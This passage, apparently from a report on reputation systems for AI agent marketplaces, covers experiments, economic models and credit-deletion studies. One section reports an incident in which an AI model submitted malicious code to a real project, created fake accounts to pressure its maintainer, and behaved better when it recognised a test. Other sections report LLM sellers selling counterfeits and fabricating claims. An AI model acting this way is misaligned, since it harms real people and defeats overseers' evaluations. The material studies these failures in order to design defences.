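| Delayed ratings | Whether to act dishonestly before ratings appeared | 16% |

These rates measure stated intent and depend on how the questions were worded. The exit question was hypothetical, since sellers had to answer it even in the first round. The re-entry question told every seller that it had committed fraud, whether or not it had. The question about order value asked only about cutting prices, which is not dishonest and was impossible because the market's prices were fixed. The lowest rate came from the only question that described the exploitative choice as dishonest.

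The sellers' actions are better evidence. In the same runs, 26 percent of the units they listed were counterfeit, and each seller reset its identity about once. In a later set of runs with ratings only, counterfeits made up 13 percent of sales, so even the rate of actual cheating varied between the two sets of runs.

The experiment is also a weak test of how well ratings deter cheating, because buyers had so much money that every unit sold. A bad rating therefore cost a seller nothing. By selling only counterfeits, a seller could have made $54 a round, compared with $16 from honest high-quality goods. GPT-4o cheated much less than a profit-maximizing seller would have.

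### What a staked guarantee changed

In another version of the market, sellers could attach a guarantee backed by an $8 stake. A buyer who received a counterfeit could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share p of guaranteed counterfeits, the seller expects to make 6 − 8p dollars on each. This is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above one-quarter.

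| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Counterfeits sold | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total net benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which staked guarantees also reduced cheating when language models sold to people.

The guarantee was optional, so a seller could still offer counterfeits without one. The totals in the table add up only if sellers made the full $6 and buyers lost the full $4 on each of the 14 remaining counterfeits. Unless the totals leave out forfeited stakes, either those goods had no guarantee or nobody challenged them. So the improvement seems to have come from sellers choosing to be honest, not from stakes they lost. Buyers could have gone further by refusing any high-quality offer that lacked a guarantee. That would have given honest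 sellers a reason to attach one and forced counterfeiters to risk $8 or find no customers.

The researchers also posted bad financial news in the sellers' shared channel. The next table shows the average number of counterfeits sold per run.

| News | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Higher marketplace fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment due in a week | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

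Guarantees made little difference to cheating in the price war, although both sides still earned more with them. Lei and colleagues suggest that guarantees work less well when shrinking margins reduce the advantage of honesty. But prices and costs in the simulation never changed, so the sellers were reacting only to the message. Even a real price cut would leave counterfeits earning $2 more than honest sales. If the high-quality price fell from $8 to $6.40, for example, honest sales would earn $2.40 and counterfeits $4.40. The price-war result may also be partly chance, because there were five runs and they varied widely.

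The news doesn't seem to have made sellers less honest overall, since they sold more counterfeits in the earlier runs without it. But sellers could not talk to each other in those runs, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

### A penalty based on complaints

A staked guarantee works only if someone can prove that the seller cheated. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a marketplace where sellers' claims cannot be checked and the only evidence is the number of customer complaints. Language models wrote listings for products from real catalogs. The researchers knew what was true of each product, so they could measure fabrication, the share of a seller's added claims that were false.

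Even when instructed to be honest, the four models tested fabricated 63 to 80 percent of their added claims under competitive pressure. Of the six wordings the researchers tried, only a warning that complaints would damage the merchant's reputation helped much, and only with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still fabricated 48 and 43 percent of their added claims. But the same prompts also told merchants that beating competitors was their only objective, or that they should ignore generic disclaimers. The tests therefore measured which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. Operators who want both sales and honesty could easily write a prompt with the same conflict.

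Yang and colleagues propose that the marketplace reduce a seller's reputation after each round by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

- D is the seller's complaint rate.
- τ is a complaint rate that the marketplace forgives, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. If 5 percent do so, the researchers' settings put τ at 7.5 percent.
- max(0, D − τ) is the excess over that rate. A seller below it pays no penalty.
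- r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1.
- λ sets how much more severe the penalty becomes as reputation rises.
- c sets the overall severity.

The penalty grows with reputation because the researchers assume that customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so those it misleads are less likely to complain. In their settings, a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. A λ of 4.6 − 1 = 3.6 compensates for this. A real marketplace would have to estimate the figure, for example from audits.

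Suppose c is 1 and 17.5 percent of a seller's customers complain, which is ten points above the forgiven rate. A seller with a perfect reputation would lose 0.46, or 2.3 stars out of five. A seller with half that reputation would lose 0.28, or 1.4 stars. Reputation also recovers a little each round, so the loss from one bad round is not permanent. Under the beta formula, by contrast, a long good record makes each new failure count for less.

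Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96 percent under a beta score, 91 percent under a flat penalty and 89 percent under the new formula without forgiveness. The rule also gave the best overall result with all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

It did this partly by moving customers away from dishonest merchants, because the penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. Merchants fabricated much less only when the researchers added a reminder, after a merchant's score fell, that its last change had hurt its sales and that it should reverse the change. When the reminder stayed in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. Without memory, merchants began fabricating again once their scores recovered.

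Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience, because merchants that faced no penalty kept fabricating. But those merchants got either no note or a neutral one instead of the reminder, so the experiment can't rule out that the penalized merchants were just doing what the reminder told them. A marketplace also can't edit the prompt of an agent that somebody else runs. It could tell the operator which change came just before the complaints, but it would have to rely on the operator to pass this on.

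A seller might try to stay just below the forgiven rate. Language models that the researchers told to do this misjudged it and fabricated 47 to 77 percent of their claims, which cost them their reputations. A more careful cheat would do better. Suppose half of misled customers complain, along with 5 percent of satisfied ones. A seller that misleads a share f of its customers then has a complaint rate of

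0.5f + 0.05(1 − f),

which reaches 7.5 percent when f is 5.6 percent. It could mislead one customer in 18 without any penalty.

Padded bills are even harder to catch through complaints. If clients notice only one padded bill in 20, they complain about 5 percent of them, the same rate at which satisfied clients complain by mistake. The complaint rate would stay at 5 percent even if the cleaner padded every bill, so someone would have to audit the bills to detect the padding.

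### When honest work looks suspicious

An honest agent can also harm its clients by protecting its record. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a mechanic whose customers want the right repair but can't tell which one they need. In Wolitzky's (2024) account of the model in *Reputation in Markets*, half of the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. An honest mechanic also wants to make the right repair, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs he made, but not whether they were the right ones.

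Suppose the right repair is worth $10 to the customer, the wrong one costs her $20, and customers think that 1 percent of mechanics are dishonest. Honest mechanics replace half of the engines and dishonest ones replace all of them, so each new engine in an unbroken run doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven engines. If customers expect honest mechanics to choose the right repair, they will hire him as long as the odds are no worse than 2 to 1. An eighth engine would raise the odds to 256 to 99, and customers would stop hiring him.

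The market then unravels in three steps:

1. After seven engines, the next car also needs one. The honest mechanic can replace it and lose all future work, or do a useless tune-up and prove that he isn't the dishonest type. The tune-up makes this job worth $30 less to him, but he expects $10 from every later job. If his discount factor is above 0.75, he does the tune-up.
2. Customers foresee this. A mechanic who does a tune-up whatever the car needs is wrong half the time, which costs the customer $5 on average. Nobody hires him after seven engines.
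3. The seventh engine is now the one that would end his business, so he has the same temptation after six. The argument repeats back to the first customer.

In general, the mechanic needs a discount factor above (u + w)/(2u + w), where u is the value of the right repair and w is the loss from the wrong one. This version assumes customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself honest. Wolitzky shows that without this assumption, the payoffs of customers and honest mechanics still approach zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

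According to Ely, Fudenberg and Levine's *When is Reputation Bad?* (2008), the most important conditions for the problem are that customers can stay away and that any conduct that would attract them sometimes looks like a bad mechanic's. Telling customers how the repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem if this information is sometimes wrong. The problem disappears if customers think that enough mechanics would always make the right repair, whatever it did to their reputations. Ely and Välimäki also found that the losses are avoidable when customers have long-term aims. Showing customers only recent repairs is less promising. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a long record of recent jobs still causes the problem, while a short one avoids it only because it contains too little information to affect customers' decisions.

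People seem to resist this temptation better than the theory predicts. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment that varied whether new partners could see a player's past choices. Reputation seldom did harm, but it also helped less than theory suggests. When protecting their reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, people usually acted on that concern.

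A data cleaner could face the mechanic's choice if many of a client's entries needed expensive research. Billing for all of that research would look like padding, so the cleaner might run a cheap lookup instead and leave the errors in place. Whether it does may depend on its instructions. Experts told to be fair almost never undertreated in Erlei and Meub's markets, but giving the right treatment didn't risk making those experts look dishonest. A buyer can reduce the temptation by judging whether the expensive work was necessary rather than how often the cleaner does it.

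### Choosing the easy cases

An agent can also improve its record by declining work that is likely to go badly. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added surgeons' rates. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that aren't recorded in a database. Even with a fair adjustment, bad luck could put a surgeon with few patients at the bottom of the ranking, and treating very ill patients adds to that risk.

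Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty have a 1 percent risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10 percent risk, so he can expect 2.8 deaths. If he turns away the 20 high-risk patients, his published death rate falls from 2.8 to 1 percent. If a fifth of them then die without the operation, expected deaths among the 100 rise from 2.8 to 4.8.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether something like this happened. Surgeons chose which patients to operate on, so comparing only those patients would have hidden the effect. The researchers therefore also followed elderly patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so report cards were unlikely to change who arrived. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994.

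The report cards led to more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Overall, however, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards were harmful, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

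These comparisons depend on the assumption that heart patients' treatment and health in the two states would otherwise have followed the same trends as elsewhere. Other studies of New York's data found large improvements in care, but most looked only at patients who had surgery.

A data cleaner can inspect a sample of a file before it accepts the job, so it could easily protect its record by declining difficult files. The marketplace should have its own software grade each file's difficulty before any cleaner sees it, and log the jobs each cleaner declines. It shouldn't punish every refusal, but it should compare cleaners on files of similar difficulty. It could also assign some jobs at random to cleaners that have agreed to take whatever they get.

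### Behaving better under observation

A record can also mislead if it comes mostly from jobs the agent knew were being watched. AISI (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The model had internet access during the test, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off.

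When AISI replayed the situation in a simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A buyer needs to know which, because the effects of better training should carry over to real jobs, but good behavior that depends on recognizing a test may not.

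Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its justifications for this were invalid. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other developers, and recommends treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A marketplace should follow that advice, and give less credit for good conduct if the agent could tell it was in a test.

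More realistic tests are one solution. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. A simpler option for a marketplace is to recheck finished jobs at random. The agent can't recognize such a check while it works, because the job is real and nobody has yet chosen it for checking.

The marketplace can then compare these jobs with ones where it announced an inspection in advance. Suppose it finds padded bills in 1 percent of the announced inspections and 6 percent of the random checks. With 100 jobs of each kind, the difference would be 1 padded bill against 6, which could easily be chance. With 300 of each, it would be 3 against 18, which is very unlikely to be chance. Random checks also deter cheating. If being caught costs the cleaner $1,050, as in the earlier example, reliably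 checking one bill in ten makes it unprofitable to pad a bill by less than $105.

### Signs to look for and how to check them

Most signs of a managed record also have an innocent explanation. The table pairs each sign with a check that can help tell whether the agent is managing its record.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent won't offer a guarantee that its competitors offer | It can't afford to lock up the money | Offer to build the stake from its earnings |
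| It has many small jobs and now bids for a large one | Its business is growing | Estimate its reliability on large jobs separately |
| Its recent work is worse than its older work | It has a new model or harder clients | Ask for the change log and whether the operator plans to close or sell |
| It has a new name but an experienced operator | The operator has launched a new product | Look up the operator's earlier agents |
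| Its complaint rate stays just below the penalty threshold | Its clients complain more than most | Audit a random sample of its bills |
| It rarely does expensive work | Its clients' files are simple | Have an agent on another model look for errors it left |
| It declines many difficult jobs | It specializes in simple ones | Compare it with others on files of equal difficulty |
| It does better when it expects an inspection | The inspected jobs were easier | Recheck similar finished jobs at random |

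A sign alone should not lower an agent's score. Suppose 5 percent of cleaners manage their records, and a sign appears in 80 percent of those cleaners and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 cleaners, the sign would appear in 40 that manage their records and 190 that don't. A marketplace that penalized all 230 would be wrong about more than four in five of them.

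## Giving newcomers and wrongly rated agents a way in

A good agent can lose customers just because its first job went badly. Suppose cleaner A does 90 percent of its jobs well and cleaner B does 60 percent, but both are new and the buyer doesn't know these rates. The buyer scores both with the beta formula, so each starts at 1/2, and always hires the one with the higher estimate. It happens to try A first, and A does the job badly. A's estimate drops to (0 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 1/3, so the buyer hires B next.

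The buyer will return to A only if B's estimate drops below 1/3, which requires B's failures to exceed twice its successes by at least two. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time has about a 21 percent chance of ever doing that badly. In the other 79 percent of cases, the buyer never hires A again, and about 40 of every 100 jobs fail instead of 10.

At each step the buyer made the best choice for the next job, given what it knew. But it learns only about the cleaner it hires. Further jobs will correct its opinion of a cleaner it thinks too well of, but it can't correct its opinion of one it thinks too badly of, because it won't hire that cleaner again.

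A shared score makes this riskier for A. If 100 buyers all start with A and keep their own records, about 10 will see it fail first and about 8 of those will never come back, but A will keep most of the others. If the 100 buyers share one score, they all react to the same first job, and there is an 8 percent chance that A loses the whole market for good. The average number of buyers who abandon A by mistake is about the same, but with a shared score A can't recover by working for buyers whose first job went well.

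*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that even a large market can settle on the worse of two products. In its model, buyers arrive one at a time, see every earlier result for both products and pick whichever looks better. The chance that nearly all of them choose the worse product does not shrink to zero as more buyers arrive. Pessimistic buyers, who mark a product down when there is little evidence about it, do no better.

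A more realistic starting estimate sometimes helps. Suppose similar cleaners succeed 92 percent of the time, and the buyer counts that rate as 25 past jobs for each agent. A's first failure then lowers its estimate only to 88 percent. B would drop below that after two failures in five jobs, and the buyer would go back to A. But if similar cleaners succeed only 60 percent of the time, A falls to 58 percent while B stays around 60, so the buyer keeps choosing B and A again gets no chance to improve its record.

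### Deliberate trials

The usual remedy is to hire the less promising agent now and then. Thompson sampling is a way of deciding how often. For each cleaner, the buyer draws a success rate from the beta distribution for its record, and hires the cleaner with the higher draw. A short record gives a wide distribution, so the buyer will sometimes draw a high rate for a cleaner with little evidence against it.

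Under Thompson sampling, A would have a one-in-three chance of getting the next job after failing its first. If B then succeeded in 6 of 10 jobs, A's chance would be 19 percent per job, and it would still be 16 percent if B had succeeded in 60 of 100. A would almost certainly get another trial long before B had done 100 jobs. If A reached 9 successes and one failure, it would win about 96 percent of jobs against a B with 60 successes in 100. Banihashem and colleagues note that the losses from Thompson sampling grow only with the logarithm of the number of jobs. If buyers always pick the agent with the best estimate, their expected losses grow in proportion to the number of jobs.

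Some buyers could also be optimists, who judge each cleaner by the top of its plausible range. After A fails once, there is a 95 percent chance that its success rate is below 78 percent. Once B has succeeded in 12 of 20 jobs, the same limit for B is about 75 percent, so an optimist would return to A. Even a small share of optimists greatly reduces the market's losses, because other buyers see their results.

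Trials should be limited to jobs where a failure does little damage and is easy to undo. No buyer should give an agent access to its live database just because the agent was picked at random. Each buyer would also rather have another buyer run the trial and then use the result.

What buyers publish after checking an agent affects how many good agents survive. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caterer that fails a check by a customer's AI agent. The caterer may be unable to handle an allergy, or it may only be busy that day. In the paper's simulations, 5,000 consumers in turn chose among 15 firms, using up to five pass-or-fail checks. Consumers stopped considering some firms, mostly good ones that had been unlucky in early checks. When consumers made all five checks before buying, an average of 13.3 firms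 survived if the results of each check were public, and 6.7 if only the overall results were. Cheaper checks also kept more firms in the market. More thorough checks could reduce the number of surviving firms when only the overall results were public.

The order in which a site shows reviews also matters. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) finds that negative reviews persist on sites that show the newest first. A bad review puts buyers off, so a newer review takes longer to replace it. Suppose half of visitors buy after seeing a good review and a tenth buy after seeing a bad one. If 10 percent of a seller's reviews are bad, 36 percent of its visitors will see a bad review.

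### When distrust of newcomers is justified

Some newcomers are cheats returning under a new name, and buyers who welcome every stranger make this profitable. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation is possible if people can freely change their names.

In one model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. In every round some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everybody except recent defectors. But if players can change their names at will, a defector can come back as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then one mistake would end cooperation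 for everyone.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers pay dues, which means that they cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them. Suppose 10 percent of players leave each round. A player who defects gains 1 point, and has a 90 percent chance of still being there in the next round, under a new name. There it loses 2 points if an established player collects dues from it. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the 1 point it could have collected itself under its old name. If established players collect dues with probability q, the expected loss is

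0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q.

This must be at least 1 to deter defection, so q must be at least 58 percent. Each time a newcomer pays dues, it loses 2 points and the established player gains only 1, so the market loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large population where players make occasional mistakes. So as long as new names are free, even the best attainable arrangement involves some mistreatment of honest newcomers.

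Dues can take the form of lower prices or going first in a trade. The retailer's newcomer already does something similar by charging $150 less than the older cleaner. In the model, starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient than making them accept worse terms, because small jobs waste opportunities while a discount benefits the buyer. But the model leaves out the risk of a single very large theft, which is the main reason to start newcomers on small jobs.

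Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a name that nobody can replace. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier per person in each market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets it certify the identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People can still use replaceable names, but others will distrust those who do, so honest newcomers choose the permanent kind and get full cooperation from the start.

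For AI agents, the intermediary would have to certify operators, and an operator might still set up a new company to get a second identifier. Permanent names also hurt agents with undeserved bad records. With free names, cleaner A could start again at 1/2, but with a permanent name it would stay at 1/3. A marketplace that prevents identity resets therefore has to offer such agents another way to regain trust.

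### An experiment in hiring beginners

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) tested the value of a first job by hiring applicants at random on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Pallais offered ten hours of data entry, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them, about three-quarters of whom had never had a job on the site, and compared them with the applicants she did not hire.

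Each worker who did the job received a public rating from one to five, based on speed, accuracy, punctuality and following instructions. Half of those hired could receive only the site's usual bland one-line comment. The other half could receive a detailed comment about their performance if they scored at least four. About 18 percent of those hired never logged any hours or returned the file, so they received no rating.

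In the next two months, 12 percent of the beginners she did not hire found any work on the site, and the group's average earnings were $10. Of those she hired and gave only the bland comment, 30 percent found work, and the group's average earnings were $27, not counting the experimental job. Experienced workers gained nothing from one more ordinary rating, but those who got detailed comments earned $187 on average, compared with $101 for those who got bland ones. The extra detail made little difference for beginners.

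The benefit seems to have come from the published information. These workers were no more likely than others to get further jobs while their profiles showed only that Pallais had hired them, but became more likely to as soon as the ratings appeared. They had worked an average of 7.6 hours, too little to learn much. The information also hurt some of them. Among workers with high ratings, those whose comment revealed a missed deadline earned $35 less over two months than similar workers whose comment did not mention it.

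Hiring a worker cost Pallais $16.64 on average and raised that worker's earnings by about $66 over six months. The employer got none of this gain, which explains why ordinary employers hire too few beginners.

The hired workers might have taken jobs from others. To check, Pallais compared job categories that received many newly rated workers with categories that received few. Employment grew more in the first group and wages fell. The hired workers did 1,010 extra hours of work a week, and she estimates that total work on the site rose by 950 hours, so they displaced few others. Even on her most conservative assumptions, the benefits exceeded the costs by more than $2,700 within six months, although the data entry itself was worthless. This part of the study is less certain, because she did not choose the categories at random.

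Her ratings measured skill and reliability. A similar trial would show whether a new data-cleaning agent can merge duplicates, but a dishonest agent could easily behave well for one job.

### Why short records keep agents out

An agent still has a short record after a single trial, and lenders face the same problem with borrowers who have little credit history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to mortgage data. Credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, by 7 to 9 percent on a standard measure. About half of this gap came from differences in the files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults. Training separate models for each group hardly helped, and neither did more advanced machine learning.

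In one study's model of mortgage lending, equally precise credit scores would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. The study also describes how the problem perpetuates itself, since people who can't borrow now will have less credit history later.

A minimum score creates the same trap for agents. With the 92 percent group rate from before, an agent with n perfect jobs scores (n + 23)/(n + 25). It needs 15 perfect jobs to reach 95 percent, or 35 jobs in total if one fails. If every buyer insists on 95 percent, no newcomer will get a first job. Because a better formula can't supply the missing jobs, newcomers need another way to get them, such as a lower minimum score for small jobs.

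### Buyers that take the first offer

Newcomers may also lose out before anyone looks at a record. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language-model agents bought meals and building work from other agents. When three sellers made offers, the buyers took the first one they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 had the most balanced result, choosing the first offer in 60 percent of cases and the third in 13 percent. The order of the search results hardly affected the leading models' choices.

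Most models contacted only a few sellers, however many they saw. Buyers did worse with 100 search results than with 3, by 4 percent for GPT-4o and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have replaced all of these and may compare offers more carefully.

The market had no ratings, and nobody learned from earlier sales. With ratings, a preference for the first offer could do lasting harm, because the fastest sellers would get the most jobs and so build the longest records. Erlei and Meub's buyers similarly crowded around the cheapest sellers. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and show them in random order, so that buyers at least compare a slower newcomer's offer with the others.

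Agents can also learn to exclude a whole group. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), 50 simple Q-learning agents played the donation game, 45 in one group and 5 in another. The groups differed only in size, but agents could see each other's group, and an assessment rule could judge help within a group differently from help between groups.

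In the mathematical analysis, some of these rules support a stable outcome in which majority agents help only each other and minority agents help nobody. With groups of 45 and 5, agents would still help in about 81 percent of encounters, so the average would look healthy even though the minority received no help. If the majority never helped anyone, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that never helped did not have the same effect on the majority.

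Cooperation was high and fair under some rules that applied standing or stern judging to each kind of encounter. The learning agents reached this outcome under fewer rules than the analysis predicted, and stern judging was among the most dependable. When help was worth less to the recipient, they reached it only if some agents started out cooperative. Smit and Santos studied agents far simpler than today's, but their result is a good reason for a marketplace to compare outcomes for newcomers, small operators and users of less common models instead of relying on one average.

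### Who pays for a way in

| Remedy | Who pays | Whom it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial quota | Buyers, or the marketplace if it covers their losses | Good newcomers and agents with an unlucky start | Operators can create new names to collect trials |
| Entry deposit | The newcomer | Newcomers with money | It keeps out good agents that can't afford it |
| Sponsor | The sponsor, who may charge the newcomer | Newcomers with connections | Sponsors may sell their support |
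| Appeal | The marketplace, or whoever loses | Agents with false complaints against them | Guilty agents will appeal too |
| Portable record | Marketplaces, which must check records and may lose agents | Agents with a history elsewhere | Operators may bring only good records |

A trial quota can be cheap. At the failure rates used earlier (8 percent for new cleaners, 3 percent for established ones), giving a newcomer a job where failure costs $200 adds an average of $10 in losses. A marketplace with 10,000 jobs a month could reserve 500 of them for newcomers, enough to give 100 newcomers five trials each. This would cost $5,000, or 50 cents per job if spread across all jobs. Requiring at least four successes would admit 92 percent of cleaners as good as A and 34 percent of those as poor as B. The quota should apply per verified operator, because otherwise operators could get more guaranteed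 work by starting over under new names. It should exclude jobs where a failure costs far more, like the retailer's merging.

Entry fees also deter resets, but a fee high enough to deter rich operators may exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players value money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If 10 percent of players leave each round, the fee would have to be about 111 points to stop wealthy players from defecting and returning, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 points in total. A refundable deposit is less of a burden, though somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits it. A large deposit may also exclude reliable agents, as a large down payment turned away many reliable Kenyan farmers in Kremer's study.

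On oDesk, established workers ran agencies that vouched for beginners in return for a share of their earnings. Pallais cites a study by Stanton and Thomas in which agency members were more likely to find a first job and earned more in it. The advantage disappeared once they had their own ratings, which is consistent with the agency's backing having substituted for a missing record. A marketplace for AI agents could make sponsors cover part of any loss caused by the agents they vouch for, which would give sponsors a reason to be selective.

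Appeals correct false reports, but they can't help cleaner A, because its first job really did fail. It needs another trial, though letting old failures expire would also help. oDesk let workers remove a rating by refunding what they had earned, which suits an honest agent with one unlucky job. But the older cleaner could have refunded its 12 bad jobs and shown buyers a record of 388 jobs with no failures, so the marketplace should keep refunded jobs visible.

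Portable records save experienced agents from starting again on every marketplace. Friedman and Resnick point out that using one identifier for more activities provides more evidence and makes a bad reputation harder to escape, but reduces privacy. An undeserved bad rating would also follow an agent to new marketplaces, so a marketplace that imports records should also import the results of appeals. The retailer's newcomer, which appeared last week, may have done 200 jobs somewhere else. Before treating it as untested, the purchasing agent could ask the newcomer's operator for signed records from every marketplace where it has worked, and keep the first job small if the operator refuses.

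## Deciding when an old failure should stop counting

A marketplace has to decide whether the older cleaner's 11 late or faulty jobs should count forever and, if not, what should make them stop counting. A forgetting factor makes all old evidence fade at the same rate, whatever it concerns. Many countries apply a sharper rule to consumer credit, requiring credit bureaus to delete true information about borrowers on a fixed date. Researchers can therefore see how lenders, employers and borrowers behave after the deletion.

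In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to remove bankruptcies after ten years and other adverse items, such as late payments, after seven. The bureaus voluntarily remove Chapter 13 bankruptcies after seven years too. Chapter 13 filers repay part of what they owe over three to five years, while Chapter 7 filers give up some assets and are released from most debts. Consumers can dispute errors at any time. The bureau must then investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it can't verify. According to the American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015), more than 90 percent of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in 2007 limited how long the bureaus could report bad news.

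The US time limits apply to the bureaus but not to lenders. Musto (2004) notes in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* that a lender with its own record of a 12-year-old bankruptcy could apparently still reject someone over it. A purchasing agent with its own memory could likewise keep using an entry that the marketplace had deleted.

### After a bankruptcy leaves the file

Musto followed about 44,000 Americans who had a Chapter 7 bankruptcy on file in July 1994. He compared the change in their credit scores in the tenth year, when the bankruptcy was removed from their files, with the change in other years. The people who gained most had scores just below the middle of the general population. The removal moved them past another 19 percent of that population, and their group's credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, presumably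 because their files contained many other negative records.

The gain in scores disappeared within about a year. By September 1997, people whose bankruptcy flag had been removed had lower scores and more late payments than their original scores predicted, and they owed about $8,200 more. Musto concludes that lenders had given them too much credit. But he compared them with people who had no bankruptcy on file, so some of the gap may come from lasting differences between the two groups.

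In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019) made a closer comparison, between Chapter 13 filers, whose flags disappear after seven years, and Chapter 7 filers, who keep theirs for another three. The two groups' finances followed almost identical paths until the Chapter 13 flags disappeared. Three years later, the deletion had raised credit card limits by about half, or $1,328, and the researchers found no sign of the long-run harm that Musto reported.

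They also checked whether the deleted bankruptcies would still have been useful to lenders. Among people with similar earlier credit scores, those with a recently deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than those who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3 percent. An old failure therefore still helped to predict new ones of the same kind after seven years or more. Deleting it gives the borrower a fresh start but makes lenders' forecasts worse.

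### Who paid for Chile's clean slate

When lenders can't tell former defaulters from everyone else, people who never defaulted may be worse off. In February 2012, a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. This cleared the records of 21 percent of the country's adults. Bureaus still reported new defaults, and within three years the number of people with a reported default had nearly returned to its earlier level.

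In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2019), Liberman, Neilson and colleagues trained one model to predict defaults on bank loans using the deleted records and another without them. They then compared new borrowing over six months among people whose predicted risk was higher, lower or about the same without the records.

| Change in predicted risk | People affected | Change in new borrowing | Average change per person |
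|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by at least 15% | 608,000 | +11.8% | +17,000 pesos |
| Rose by at least 15% | 2.1 million | −6.4% | −14,000 pesos |

Across the two groups, borrowing fell by 3.5 percent, or about $40 million in six months. Poorer borrowers lost the largest share of their credit. The typical borrower who lost credit had never defaulted but otherwise resembled people who had. Interest rates on small loans rose from 26 to about 31 percent after the deletion and reached almost 35 percent within a year, while rates on large loans didn't change. Seth Zimmerman, who worked on the study, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that limits on information often hurt the kinds of people they are meant to help.

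The researchers calculated these figures on the assumption that the deletion did not affect people whose predicted risk hardly changed. They tested this by comparing borrowing among such people just above and just below the 2.5 million peso limit, and found no difference.

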